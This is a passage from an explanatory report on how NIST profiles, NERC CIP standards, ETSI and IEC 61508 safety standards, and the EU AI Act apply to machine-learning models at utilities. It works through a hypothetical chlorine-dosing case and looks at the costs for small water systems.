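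Sheh and Stanley's examples include plant monitoring that detects when conditions leave the range in which engineers verified the model, and robots with simple fail-safe controllers. They want the profile to account for old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources, and they ask operators to report where existing guidance is confusing or contradictory. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the profile as a concept note. During 2026, NIST began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on many of its pages, so finding these documents may require searching for both terms.

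A separate profile on cybersecurity is further along. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. The systems to be secured include AI that power grids use to balance loads, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.

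The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the main themes of a January workshop, including the need for consistent terms, more specific guidance and a profile that stays stable over time. In mid-November, the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". The next step is a first full public draft, so a final version is probably some way off.

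On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a new draft of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on software agents, so it will help a utility considering an agent more than one with an anomaly detector on its tanks.

### Security standards for the North American grid

Large power companies in the United States and much of Canada must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. NERC writes them, and in the United States FERC approves them and can enforce them with fines. They cover computers and networks in general, so a utility has to work out how they apply to a trained model.

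CIP-010, for example, requires utilities to record the software, open network ports and security patches on important systems, and to authorise changes to this baseline. The security consultancy Ampyx Cyber points out in *AI Change Management for Utilities* that a vendor's update can change how a model behaves without changing the baseline. A utility could therefore comply with the standard and never learn that its model had changed. The nightly test on stored inputs described earlier would reveal many such changes.

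Another standard, CIP-004-7, covers staff training and access to protected systems and information. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that, after their 2026 audits, FERC's staff raised the issue of AI tools' access under this standard. An AI assistant that reads a utility's network diagrams could pass them to its vendor, so the utility has to control the tool's access as carefully as an employee's.

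FERC approved CIP-015-2 on 10 August 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline*. The standard requires utilities to monitor traffic inside their protected networks as well as at the boundary. Many products that do this use anomaly detectors, so the standard may bring more trained models into control centres, but it doesn't set a maximum rate of missed detections for them. The CIP standards apply mainly to large power stations and high-voltage networks, and don't cover water utilities.

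### ETSI and functional-safety standards

CISA and ASD's ACSC write that current international standards for AI mostly suit office computing. The agencies direct operators to three ETSI documents: a general guide to the cybersecurity of AI, a set of baseline requirements, and a report on securing the supply of training data. ETSI has since reissued the baseline requirements as a full European standard, EN 304 223.

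The ETSI baseline has 13 principles, covering a system from design to disposal. Under one of them, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. A utility that wrote this into a contract would be less exposed to the unnoticed updates that CIP-010 can miss. But the ETSI documents are about security, so a vendor could follow them all and still supply a model that handles a worn sensor badly.

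Functional-safety standards are meant to prevent physical harm, whatever the cause. Under IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, engineers assign each protective function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. At SIL 1, a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency cut-off, must fail less than one time in ten when needed. Each higher level reduces the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten.

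Learned detectors fall far short of this. Of the eleven detectors that Ozbek and colleagues trained on clean SWaT data, the one that missed the fewest attack records still missed 14% of them. If each record were a separate emergency, that rate would be too high even for SIL 1. Engineers must also show that they developed the software methodically, which is hard when a network's behaviour comes from its training data. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

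ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, distinguishes models that are part of a safety function from models that can affect one only indirectly, for example by causing more emergencies. It describes methods but contains no requirements that a company could certify a product against. Its committee has been working on a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to provide those requirements. For now, the simplest way to satisfy a safety assessor is to keep the model out of the safety function, as with the separate float switch at the reservoir.

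### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for uses it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Road traffic here means systems such as signal control, while vehicles come under separate approval laws.

The EU AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. For infrastructure, a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act) describes it more narrowly as a component that directly protects people or the infrastructure but isn't necessary for the system to function. One of its examples is a system that monitors water pressure. On this reading, a machine learning controller that runs the pumps might not count as a safety component because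 the water supply depends on it, even though its errors could do more harm than a monitor's.

The recital also excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity, so a program that only looks for intruders in network traffic would not count. But many anomaly detectors catch failing pumps as well as false readings, and a vendor who sells one for both purposes can't rely on the exclusion.

The Act places most duties on the provider, usually the vendor. Providers must design a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life. They must state its accuracy in the instructions, though the Act sets no minimum. Backups and fail-safe plans can help meet the robustness requirement. If a model keeps learning in use, providers must reduce the risk that its own biased outputs distort its later training. They must also protect the system against poisoning and evasion where appropriate,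 build in automatic logs and human oversight, and monitor its performance after the sale. For infrastructure, providers assess their own compliance, so no outside inspector has to test the model before it is sold.

The utility must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous. It must also keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short to trace a slow fault. The flow meter's error grew over a year, so a plant that kept only six months of logs would no longer have the records from when it began.

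These duties were due to begin for infrastructure in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, begin on 2 August 2028. Systems already in use on the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities have their own deadline. A private water company could therefore run an older model for years without meeting the new requirements.

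### One case: advice on chlorine dosing

Suppose a vendor sells a waterworks a model that recommends a chlorine dose every 15 minutes, based on the water's flow, temperature and quality. An operator approves each change. Too little chlorine can leave germs alive, and far too much can make the water unsafe to drink.

| Instrument | Does it apply? | Main effect at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance | Yes, but voluntary | Staff log and approve recommendations, and decide when to return to the old dosing rule |
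| NIST profiles | Voluntary and unfinished | Later, a common way to state requirements to the vendor |
| CIP standards | No, because they cover the power grid | None |
| ETSI baseline | If the vendor or contract adopts it | The vendor tests security again after a major update |
| IEC 61508 | To a separate safety cut-off, not to the advice | Engineers show how reliably the cut-off works |
| EU AI Act | In the EU, from December 2027, if the model is a safety component | The vendor states the model's accuracy and monitors it; the utility oversees it and keeps logs |

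Whether the AI Act applies would depend largely on the vendor's stated purpose for the model. A vendor who sells it to save chemicals could argue that other equipment protects the public. The same model looks much more like a safety component if the vendor advertises it as protection against under-dosing. The Act also exempts some low-risk uses, such as narrow preparatory tasks, if they don't materially influence a decision. A model whose recommendations an operator approves 96 times a day would probably not qualify for this exemption.

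A plant could follow every applicable rule and guideline and still miss the faulty flow meter that led to 6% too little chlorine. The logs would be complete, the operator would have approved each dose, and a cut-off designed for dangerous extremes would not trigger. The joint guidance comes closest to preventing the error, because it recommends training staff to check a model's output against alternative sensors. A waterworks could do this by regularly comparing the chlorine used with the volume of water a second meter records.

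### Cost, small utilities and old equipment

American water utilities have already opposed security rules, partly because of their cost. In March 2023, the EPA told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the requirement in court, and two associations of water utilities joined them. One of their objections was the burden on small systems. The EPA withdrew the requirement that October. The dispute was about basic security, and checks on machine learning models would add to the cost.

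Small utilities have a fair complaint, because many of these costs are no lower for a utility with fewer customers. If testing and monitoring a model costs $50,000 a year, that is $25 per customer for a utility with 2,000 customers, but 10 cents for one with 500,000.

A small utility can decline to use a model. The NSA, one of the partner agencies, summarises the joint guidance as advising operators to adopt AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025). A utility that can't afford to monitor a dosing model can keep its old dosing rule. Declining is harder when a vendor builds the model into equipment that the utility needs anyway, so the option to switch AI features off matters most to small buyers.

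Some of the recommended measures, such as logging, are also cheap. The dosing model would make about 35,000 recommendations a year, so a log that uses 200 bytes for each would take up 7 megabytes. Paying someone to read the log costs far more, but even an unread log can help after an incident. The agencies also let operators rely partly on a vendor's tests instead of building their own test site, though such tests can't show how the model will behave with one plant's worn sensors.

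The agencies acknowledge that many plants have old devices that lack standard data formats and have little computing power, and that operators may have to change their systems before adding AI. Running the model on a separate computer makes up for the lack of computing power, but it doesn't make an old controller's readings more trustworthy.

In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that delay will make the risks harder to manage. They compare the spread of AI with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and say that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in or reverse course. The 2026 attacks on exposed water-system controllers support the comparison. This is a good reason to avoid unnecessary connections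 and keep the older controls in working order. A small utility can do both before any of the standards are finished.
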